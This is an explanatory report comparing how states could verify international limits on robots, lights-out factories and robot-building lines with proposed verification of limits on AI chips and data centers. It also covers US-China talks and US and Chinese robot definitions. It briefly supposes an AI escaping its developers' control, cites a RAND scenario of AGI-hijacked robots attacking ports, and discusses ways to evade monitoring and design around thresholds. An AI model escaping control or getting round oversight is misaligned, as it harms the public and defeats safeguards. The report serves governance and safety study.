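# Verifying international limits on robots and automated factories, compared with limits on AI computing power

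## What would be limited and what inspectors would have to establish

International limits on robots and automated factories are one proposed way to slow the changes that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring. States would restrict the machines through which AI can act on the physical world: fleets of robots, factories that run without workers, and production lines on which robots build more robots. Any such agreement would need verification, which is how each party judges whether the others are complying. No international body has verified a limit on robots. Researchers have studied limits on the chips and data centers that AI runs on in much more depth, and most of the concepts for limiting robots and verifying those limits come from that work.

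### Why limit robots at all

AI systems still depend on people for nearly all physical work. People build and repair the power plants, run the chip factories and replace failed parts in the data centers. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, or a small group used one to seize power, the AI or the group would still need a great many people to keep working, and those people could refuse. Robots that could do the mining, construction and maintenance would end that dependence. Supporters of limits on robots want to preserve it as a safeguard that works even if nobody understands what goes on inside the AI.

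The dependence has a political side too. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this need has quietly held rulers to account. A state whose factories and arsenals ran without people could ignore them, as some oil-rich governments already do. (Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, is not campaigning for limits. He thinks a complete halt would be very hard to keep up.)

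The speed of growth also matters. An ordinary factory boom ends when firms run out of people to staff new factories. Binder argues that robots remove this constraint because factories can make workers too. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Software that could do every remote job could also steer a robot, and most of the hardware already exists. Human operators have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces labor at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night.

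To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it produces all its own inputs. Assuming no new technology, he calculates that physical output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays.

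That figure is a maximum for an economy that has already automated. If the same economy reinvested only half its output, Binder's doubling time would be 20 months. Starting from today's economy, he expects total production to take several years to double, while robot output climbs from near zero to tens of millions of units.

One objection is that some jobs will resist automation and hold back the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short, since workers released from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This reply seems too quick, because it holds only if the released workers can do that task, and a laid-off truck driver cannot service a chip-making machine next month. If the remaining tasks call for rare skills, growth would stall much earlier. The argument also assumes AGI, and Binder describes current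 AI as not close to it. The case for limiting robots on grounds of speed is therefore conditional, and the timing is unknown. The case based on dependence requires much weaker assumptions, since robots could erode the need for human workers without any yearly doubling.

### Why chips came first

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this looks like a promising place to intervene. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns from data) and computing power. Data, algorithms and the finished model are all information, which anyone who has a copy can easily duplicate, so counting copies is of little use. Chips are physical objects, so each one can be in only one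 place at a time, and a seller can refuse to supply it.

Sastry and colleagues add that large AI projects need thousands of chips in data centers that draw a lot of power, which makes them detectable, and that a few firms dominate several steps in making the chips. Computing power is also easy to quantify. Analysts can convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, and add up a country's total. Limits on computing power have a known gap, though, because some AI, such as specialized military systems, may be dangerous while using little of it.

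Like AI computing hardware, robots are physical objects that an inspector can count, but it is harder to say what the total would mean. A welding arm, a warehouse cart and a walking machine with hands are all robots. A common unit might measure strength, dexterity, hours of work or the number of people replaced, and each choice would give a different ranking of who has the most. Robot parts are also less distinctive. Binder compares a humanoid robot to a car because both are made of metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. These are dual-use goods, meaning that the same equipment serves permitted and restricted purposes, so a country that gave them up would lose much more than its robots.

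### Three possible objects of a limit

"Limit robots" could mean at least three different agreements, and they would send inspectors looking for different things.

An agreement could cap fleets, meaning the robots that a country has in use. Most robots in factories today are industrial robots, which are programmable arms and similar machines that usually stay in one place. Humanoid robots are mobile, have a roughly human shape and are meant for many tasks. Inspectors would have to establish how many machines of the covered types exist across every workplace that might own one. Binder expects an automated workforce to consist of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of all sizes, so a cap on humanoids alone would leave most of that workforce uncapped.

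A limit on lights-out factories would apply to plants that can run for long periods with no workers on the production floor. This is hard to inspect, because finding 200 employees at their stations doesn't show that the plant needs them. To learn whether production would stop if they all went home, inspectors would have to study the machinery and its control software, or watch the plant at night for a long time. A government that wanted to cheat could keep workers the plant didn't need.

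The narrowest option is a limit on robot-building lines, where other robots increasingly do the assembly. It addresses the growth argument most directly, because these lines would produce the extra workers. There should also be far fewer of them than there are workplaces with robots. Inspectors would have to establish what each declared line makes and how much of it, and then that no ordinary-looking factory elsewhere is also building robots. The second task would be harder if robot-building lines use little distinctive equipment.

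The difference between a rule on numbers and a rule on behavior matters for all of these limits. A rule on numbers limits how many machines or plants exist, or their size or output, such as "no more than 100,000 humanoid robots". A rule on behavior limits what a machine or its software may do, such as "no robot may assemble another robot unless a person supervises". An inspector who counts 120,000 robots under the first rule has found a violation, and can count again the next year. Under the second rule, a robot arm might weld car frames on Monday and, after someone loads a different program, robot torsos on Tuesday, which an inspector visiting on Monday would not see. Checking behavior therefore takes continuous monitoring, or records that the host cannot alter.

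Limits on chips raise the same difficulty, but some proposals at least specify numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them would forbid training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, with ceilings ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Each ceiling is a quantity that inspectors can try to measure, used as a proxy for the harm an AI system might do. Someone would still have to monitor how the chips are used, because the same chips can carry out ten permitted training runs or one forbidden one. For robots, the parties would first have to agree on what quantity to use as a proxy for the danger.

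### Three tasks for any regime

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that wherever someone has enough capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They split the job into three tasks. Their analysis covers only data-center AI chips and leaves out even consumer graphics cards. It does not cover robots, so the right-hand column below is this report's own extension of their scheme. In both columns, a declared site is one that a state has reported and opened to checks, and hidden capacity is unreported capacity that the agreement covers.

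| Task | AI chips, following Koopmanschap and Barten | Robots and automated plants (extension) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep declared capacity within the rules | No monitored facility violates the agreement | No declared fleet, plant or line exceeds its permitted numbers or does forbidden work |
| Bring new production under control | All new chips in scope go into monitored facilities | All new robots in scope enter a register, and owners declare new automated plants and robot-building lines before starting them |
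| Find hidden capacity | Inspectors detect existing chips outside the regime and bring them into monitored facilities | Inspectors detect undeclared robots, lights-out factories and robot-building lines |

The limits on robots resemble those on chips, but some would be less convenient to apply. For declared capacity, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power as a last resort when inspectors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing. This works because the regime they describe first gathers the chips into monitored buildings, where one switch can stop them all. A factory could be stopped the same way, but a fleet of mobile robots could not, since the robots run on batteries and are useful largely because they can be in many places at once. Manufacturers could build in a remote off-switch, but inspectors would have to trust that nobody had removed it.

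Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and, in the worst case, halt production altogether. They consider this workable because only a handful of plants and suppliers worldwide can do the critical steps. Halting production of the motors and batteries used in robots would also stop the car industry, so it is a far less believable threat.

The two cases could differ most in the search for hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first task to fail for chips, as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks and the buildings that house it come to look like any others. They also point out that if a regime captures all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden stocks afterwards. A stock missed in that search may still be big enough for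 a violation.

The same relief applies to robots only if the hidden stock cannot build more robots. A robot-building line that inspectors miss at the start could keep producing robots outside any register the parties set up, so inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted. A secret chip factory would in principle create the same problem, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build one for frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex. For robots, much depends on whether a state could hide a working robot-building line together with the flow of motors, batteries and electronics it would consume. Inspectors might detect the line through its suppliers if it got those parts from outside.

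Koopmanschap and Barten also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or specify what should happen after someone detects a violation. An international agreement would have to settle both. A national regulator can enter a factory under its own country's law, but a foreign inspector can enter only if the host country has agreed to it. The host's reasons for refusing (trade secrets, military work, embarrassment) apply fully to advanced manufacturing.

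### Where diplomacy stands

The published US–China wording on AI contains no limit on robots. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both sides, which differ mainly in vocabulary. Neither mentions robots, automated factories or any method of verification.

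Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest thing to a relevant commitment, because some of the systems it would cover are armed machines. However, it concerns who authorizes a major military action and doesn't limit the number of machines or factories. It also rests on an official's account of a conversation, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points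 out, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) could find no further details.

Outside analysts expect little more for now. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even for the incident channel, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Limits on chips are further along in one respect, since Washington already restricts which ones Chinese buyers may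 purchase, but these are export controls that one country imposes on its own sellers, and they give nobody a right to inspect a Chinese data center.

An agreement between the United States and China to stop would not be enough. Binder observes that they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them, and that any country that did so anyway could become vastly richer within a few years.

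## What published analyses conclude about data centers and robots

There is no treaty on robots to examine, so the evidence starts with theoretical work on how states could verify agreements about AI. Most of this work is about data centers. The broadest study also covers mobile machines with AI on board, and its conclusions about those are much more pessimistic. However, its main example is weapons, so these conclusions may not apply to a warehouse robot or a car plant.

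### Verdicts from pessimistic assumptions

Harack, Trager and colleagues rate several kinds of AI agreement by how well states could check each other's compliance in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025). They deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers will be able to train a large AI system across many small, scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring only giant data centers would not be enough. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of computing power can achieve, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern even that work in detail.

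A verification scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions, but one that fails under them might still work well where there is less to hide.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same period. These ratings are expert judgments, since nobody has tried either kind of verification.

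The data-center rating improves because of a proposed way to check a computation without seeing it. While the host's chips work, its equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data. These codes don't reveal the data, but they prevent the host from substituting something else later. The host would then bring the real data to a neutral data center that both sides had built and inspected. Software there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test whether the computation had followed the rules, and release only the result. Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments, and new devices on the network cables might also be able to produce them.

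Harack and colleagues think a crash program could cover a few key data centers in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. The favorable conclusion depends heavily on a neutral data center secure enough for both sides to trust, and they acknowledge that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build one.

The scheme is meant to ease the "transparency-security tradeoff." Inspectors need information to confirm compliance, but the same information can make the host easier to attack. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces against him. The tradeoff gets more severe the more inspectors have to learn beyond whether the host complied.

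### Four ways to check a mobile device

Harack and colleagues chose autonomous weapons as their example because they expected secrecy to cause the most trouble there. They consider four things a state might try to prove about a device that carries an AI model (the program that training produces).

A state could show that a weapon's AI controls only certain functions. A drone's AI might steer, for instance, but have no connection to the trigger. The state would have to reveal the hardware design to a neutral examiner, probably demonstrate the device, and somehow repeat this for every device of that class. The examiner would learn much more about the weapon than the agreement requires, and almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy plan countermeasures. The owner could also rewire the device afterwards, though a later inspection, an informant or captured wreckage might expose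 the change. Or the owner could leave the device unchanged and have an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire, but the weapon would then have to stay in contact with that system, and an enemy may jam the signal.

Another option is to show that the hardware has too little processing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. Inspectors would not need to understand the software. Harack and colleagues consider both of these hardware checks technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate the exposure.

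A state could instead show that the device contains a compliant model. Inspectors would test the model and then confirm that the same model is in the device. Harack and colleagues raise the problem that the owner can update the device's software after inspectors have verified it, much as a factory can reprogram a welding arm the day after a visit.

Harack and colleagues list several speculative remedies. The device might display a fingerprint of the model it has loaded, or its chips might run only models that inspectors have licensed. In the strictest version, the hardware and an encrypted model would work only with each other, which would also block the legitimate updates that operators often make. They guess that the least speculative version might take several years of focused effort, if it is feasible at all.

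Finally, a state could try to show that it has used the device lawfully. The chip could enforce simple rules, much as consumer satellite-navigation receivers must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes. But an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that may switch itself off in battle, and an owner can study the test software on the device to find ways around it. Alternatively, the device could log what it did and commit to the log cryptographically, and a neutral body could analyze the log, perhaps years later. Logging needs no speculative technology, though a machine that operates for months may produce more data than it can store. The neutral body would still have to turn legal requirements into tests a computer can run, or let people read the logs. Harack and colleagues call proof of lawful use the most challenging of the four.

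### RAND's doubts about inspecting robots in bulk

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, examines the risk that an attacker could use AGI to hijack civilian robots in the United States. In one of its scenarios, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads. The paper explicitly excludes robots that a hostile country builds and uses for war.

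Vermeer and colleagues worry most about machines that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. They discuss bans on such combinations and find them hard to enforce. Malicious makers might ignore a ban, and law-abiding ones might follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Our own example is a company that sells a permitted robot and a powerful processor as separate products, which the buyer then plugs together. Vermeer and colleagues add that there will probably be so many robots that audits and inspections might be difficult to scale up.

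Their point about wording seems right, and it would apply to a treaty as much as to a national law. Their point about scale is weaker. They don't estimate how many inspectors the job would take, and inspectors could check a register of robots without seeing every robot. If one robot in 100 were unregistered, a random check of 300 would find at least one unregistered robot about 95% of the time, whether the country had 100,000 robots or 10 million. Making the check random would be difficult, because inspectors would need access to any workplace that might have robots, and a sample drawn from known workplaces would miss robots in hidden ones. Sampling would also do little to check a rule on behavior.

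### Designs for limits on computing power

Researchers have taken verification for data centers much further, into designs with named components. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the job into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

- The host produced its declared AI models and their outputs in the way it says.
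- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
- Declared uses account for all the computing done in known data centers.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

A cheater will choose the claim that is easiest to fake, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification. A full version of each layer would cover all four claims by itself, so a state could lose confidence in one layer and still have the others.

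| Layer proposed by Baker and colleagues | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
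| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use, while trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Researchers have yet to solve parts of the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
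| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties have trouble checking the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, whereas the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. The whole design covers only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months. A single robot falls far below that scale, although the combined chips in a very large fleet under one operator might reach it.

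*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers some of the same technology but puts more weight on what inspectors could do if that technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They set three goals: find the chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirm that safety tests examine the real model.

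Published analyses favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Data centers can be hard to detect, and developers may learn to split training among many of them, while chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none left. Devices that report a chip's location could replace some visits once engineers have made them hard to tamper with.

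Scher and Thiergart would have each data center record what its chips did, so that inspectors could rule out a large training run. Inspectors would re-run part of the recorded work on hardware that both sides trust. If the results matched the record, they could add up the chip-hours it accounted for and see whether the remaining chip-hours were enough for a violation. For the safety tests, both sides would agree on code to run inside a protected part of a chip, where neither could see the other's secrets. They would also check that the model being tested matched the one in use.

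They also propose a physical restriction that needs no access to the host's code. Engineers could connect a group of, say, 128 chips to each other with fast links but to anything outside the group with only a slow link. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model produces but not the constant exchange of updates needed to train across many groups. Inspectors could then verify compliance with a rule on behavior mostly by checking hardware and cables.

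Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of these tools need years of research before they can be used, but that physical access can often substitute for them. MIRI's plain-language *Summary* of their work, from 2026, repeats that inspectors could start visiting data centers almost immediately with current technology. It also says that AI capabilities are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so better access would not answer every question about what a model can do.

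*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these elements in a draft treaty. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The treaty would forbid the largest training runs, require approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones, and leave small ones unrestricted.

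To enforce this, coalition members would look for existing chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity data and whistleblowers. They would also use challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, at another state's request. Owners would have to move all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Authorities would track new chips from the factory so that none went missing on the way. States outside the agreement would face export controls and, if they pressed ahead, sanctions or stronger measures.

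Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring chips would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If that trend continues, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better AI methods. Members would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They concede that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

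The draft makes an exception for safe, narrow uses of AI and gives self-driving cars as an example. So even a very strict agreement on computing power could allow a large class of machines that act in the physical world.

### Whether the comparison holds for civilian machines

The research doesn't rule out that states could learn to verify limits on robots as well as on data centers. Harack and colleagues' low rating applies to secret weapons and to rules about the AI inside them. They set aside rules on general hardware capabilities and on deployment, and they say they have probably missed approaches that would be reasonable for civilian devices, where secrecy matters less. They leave open whether inspectors could count civilian robots, and they mention in a footnote that future work could explore a limited supply of "robots of a given category".

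The gap between the ratings seems to come from how inspectors can get the information they need. Secrecy alone cannot explain it, since Harack and colleagues assume that militaries use data centers for secret work too. Software in a neutral facility can examine secret data without showing it to anyone, but nobody has an equally mature way to examine a missile's wiring. This hardly matters for a warehouse robot on open sale, because a foreign government can buy one and take it apart. Inspectors could count such robots without opening them.

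Counting is difficult because a state can easily prove that something exists by showing it, but proving that it has nothing else hidden is much harder. Harack and colleagues describe this problem for AI in general. If inspectors know roughly how many chips a country has and can account for nearly all of them, few are left to use for cheating. The same method would work for robots if inspectors had a trustworthy total, but that total would be less certain than the one for chips because robot parts are less distinctive.

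Automated factories are in some ways closer to data centers than robots are, because they stay at one address, so inspectors can return to them and leave instruments there. But these studies offer no comparable design for verifying limits on fully automated factories. Vermeer and colleagues come closest by suggesting a ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, but they don't say how to verify the ban.

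### Software and permitted robots

A skeptic can reply that counting robots would mean little because their software can change after the count. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker could be "one software update or hack away" from turning robots against the people around them. They are concerned about hijacking, but an owner can change the software more easily than a hacker can. A state might declare 100,000 warehouse robots, pass every inspection and then load software that sets them to assembling more robots. The rule would then be vulnerable to software updates, the problem it was supposed to avoid.

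The strength of this reply depends on how the parties write the limit. It defeats a cap on "construction robots" that exempts warehouse robots with the same arms and hands, because the exemption rests on the owner's stated purpose. A cap on every robot with certain physical abilities would hold up much better, because new software could change what the 100,000 machines do but not how many there are. Better software could also make each robot more productive, just as better algorithms get more out of a chip, so the parties might have to lower the cap over time.

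Physical restrictions would also help. Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving a robot only the hardware its job requires, which could mean fewer joints, weaker motors, a smaller processor or no hands. A software update cannot add a hand, but an owner could still attach one, so inspectors would need to return to check for added parts. Limits on the processor are less convincing for factory robots than for weapons, because a robot arm can be connected by cable to a computer in the next room, while a weapon that relies on a distant computer may lose its signal.

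Restricting capabilities reduces usefulness, and Vermeer and colleagues accept that it has economic costs. Companies now sell chips specialized for running finished models, but MIRI's *Summary* warns that a determined state might manage to train new models on them. A robot built for one task may be similarly adaptable. For a limit on numbers to keep working when software changes, it should cover every machine with the relevant physical abilities, whatever the owner says it is for.

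## How existing rules define AI chips, robots and automated plants

A cap on every robot with certain physical abilities needs a list of those abilities, precise enough that a foreign inspector and a factory manager would agree on which machines it covers. Nobody has written such a list for a treaty, but researchers have defined AI chips for proposed treaties, and in 2026 the United States and China each wrote a definition of robots into their trade rules. These definitions show which parts of writing such a list people already know how to do.

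### Computing power as a number

The four caps on AI training that Koopmanschap and Barten list differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a worldwide "pause button" with a cap ten times higher than the treaty's. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) propose the highest caps.

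| Proposal | Operations above which training is illegal | Operations above which training needs a license or monitoring | Computing speed above which regulation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> per second (about 100 H100s) |
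| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The proposals set different limits on training but use the same units, so anyone can convert one limit into another. The H100 figures for Miotti and Aguirre are based on Scher and colleagues' rating of the chip at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

Chips also differ in the length of the numbers they work with. Scher and colleagues account for this with total processing performance, a measure also used in US export controls on chips. It equals 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number multiplied). An H100 does 494.5 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

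MIRI's draft covers any cluster of chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a job. The draft adds up the speed or memory of the chips in a cluster, so using weaker chips doesn't raise the total a country can have in one. For example, 160 chips with a tenth of an H100's speed count the same as 16 H100s. MIRI chose its thresholds to leave out most households. It estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the thresholds equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers.

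Even this definition requires more than counting chips, because an inspector can't tell from an inventory whether chips in two cities are working on the same job.

### How a computing limit goes out of date

The number of operations is only a rough guide to what an AI system can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats training thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include later training and the computation used to run the finished model. Scher and colleagues partly address this by setting a separate cap of 10<sup>23</sup> operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

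Better algorithms are a bigger problem. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only about a week to do 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today will take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could then train a model in about a week that matches the result of the largest run the draft now permits. On the same trend, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest caps equals about six years of progress.

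Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that thresholds have to fall over time. Better hardware is another reason to lower them, because the same computing power fits into a smaller building each year. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit. This power is easy to write into a treaty but could be hard to use, since every cut would extend the rules to owners they had not covered before. Inspectors could still check an outdated cap as easily as a new one, but it would prevent less.

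### What counts as a robot

The international standard ISO 8373 defines a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that has "a degree of autonomy" and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. CSET's *RFI Response*, a submission to the US Commerce Department from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes this definition. It also lists what the International Federation of Robotics does not consider robots: software, drones, voice assistants, autonomous cars, cash machines and smart washing machines.

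This may be good enough for statistics, but a treaty would need to specify how much autonomy "a degree" means and explain why a driverless car doesn't count. The federation's list also leaves unclear whether a self-driving excavator is a robot or a vehicle, which matters a great deal for a limit on machines that can replace construction workers.

Companies don't apply the existing definitions consistently. CSET notes that some report warehouse robots as industrial robots and others don't, so published totals can be too high or too low. Announcements are even less reliable. In 2011 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced a plan to have 1 million robots in its factories by 2014, but by 2016 it had 40,000. Companies have reason to exaggerate their robot fleets to investors, but under a cap they would have reason to understate them.

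### The American list

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. It also keeps a "Covered List" of products that it won't approve for security reasons. On July 28, 2026, it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the list. The FCC (2026) acted on the findings of a government panel, which warned that foreign agents could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

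The law firm Wiley sets out the definition in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A device must meet all of these conditions:

- It can move on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from its human operator, following commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation, data collection or remote command.

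The definition excludes connected vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed robots such as factory arms. It includes many robot vacuum cleaners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. Including them makes some sense if the worry is spying, because a vacuum cleaner with a camera moves around people's homes. The definition would be nearly useless for limiting automated production, because it leaves out the arms that factories use.

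The US rule doesn't limit how many robots anyone owns. According to the FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026), companies can keep selling models that are already approved, and the rule doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies. It also exempts robots made in the United States if domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

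### China's export licenses

China's rule relies much more on measurements. The Commerce Ministry and the customs agency announced it on November 30, 2026, and it takes effect on December 29. Exporters will need a license to ship certain legged robots, which the ministry considers useful for military reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026).

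The full announcement is available in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). A robot needs a license if it meets any one of these criteria:

| Measure | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
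| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |
| Working temperature | 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder | Same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite | Same |

The rule also covers complete joint units (motor, gears and electronics together) specially designed for these robots. A joint needs a license if its maximum torque, or turning force, exceeds 200 newton-meters and it delivers more than 100 newton-meters per kilogram of its weight. A 300 newton-meter joint that weighs 3.5 kg would be exempt, because it delivers only about 86 newton-meters per kilogram.

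Press accounts differ on whether the rule covers humanoids. HotNews' *China restricționează exporturile într-un domeniu de viitor în care este lider mondial*, citing CNBC, said it restricts very large and powerful humanoids. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* reported that finished two-legged humanoids appear to be broadly exempt. The Azerbaijani site Metbuat.az gave both accounts in one article.

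The ministry's text supports AP's account. Robots with one or two legs are exempt unless someone can combine them into a robot that the rule covers. However, the text's controls on software and technical knowledge apply to all legged robots, including humanoids, as the Montenegrin site Mondo pointed out. A company could therefore export a finished humanoid without a license but would need one to export the technology behind its hands. It is unclear from the text how the software controls apply to programs already installed on an exempt robot.

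### Designing to the threshold

The R1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, weighs less than 30 kg with its battery. It is exempt from China's hardware controls because it has two legs. If a treaty dropped that exemption and relied only on the 80 kg threshold, the R1 would still be more than 50 kg below it. A country could own 100,000 of them, weighing up to 3,000 tonnes in total, without having to declare any. This would not require cheating, since Unitree was already advertising the R1 when the ministry announced its rule.

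Global Times (2026) reported that an official at China's industry ministry expected the country to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026.

Different definitions sort the same machines very differently:

| Machine | ISO definition and federation's exclusions | US list (if foreign-made and a new model) | China's hardware controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed welding arm | Robot | Exempt | Exempt |
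| Unitree R1 | Robot | Covered | Exempt |
| Four-legged robot weighing 90 kg | Robot | Covered | Covered |
| Networked robot vacuum weighing 4 kg | Robot | Covered | Exempt |
| Driverless car | Not a robot | Exempt | Exempt |

How a rule combines its conditions affects how easily a manufacturer can design around it. The US list covers a robot only if it meets every condition, so removing one feature is enough to avoid coverage. *准入式贸易管控* (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026), by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, tells robot makers that they can keep a product's weight or connection speed below the US thresholds, or leave out the network component. It warns that such changes should have genuine technical and commercial reasons.

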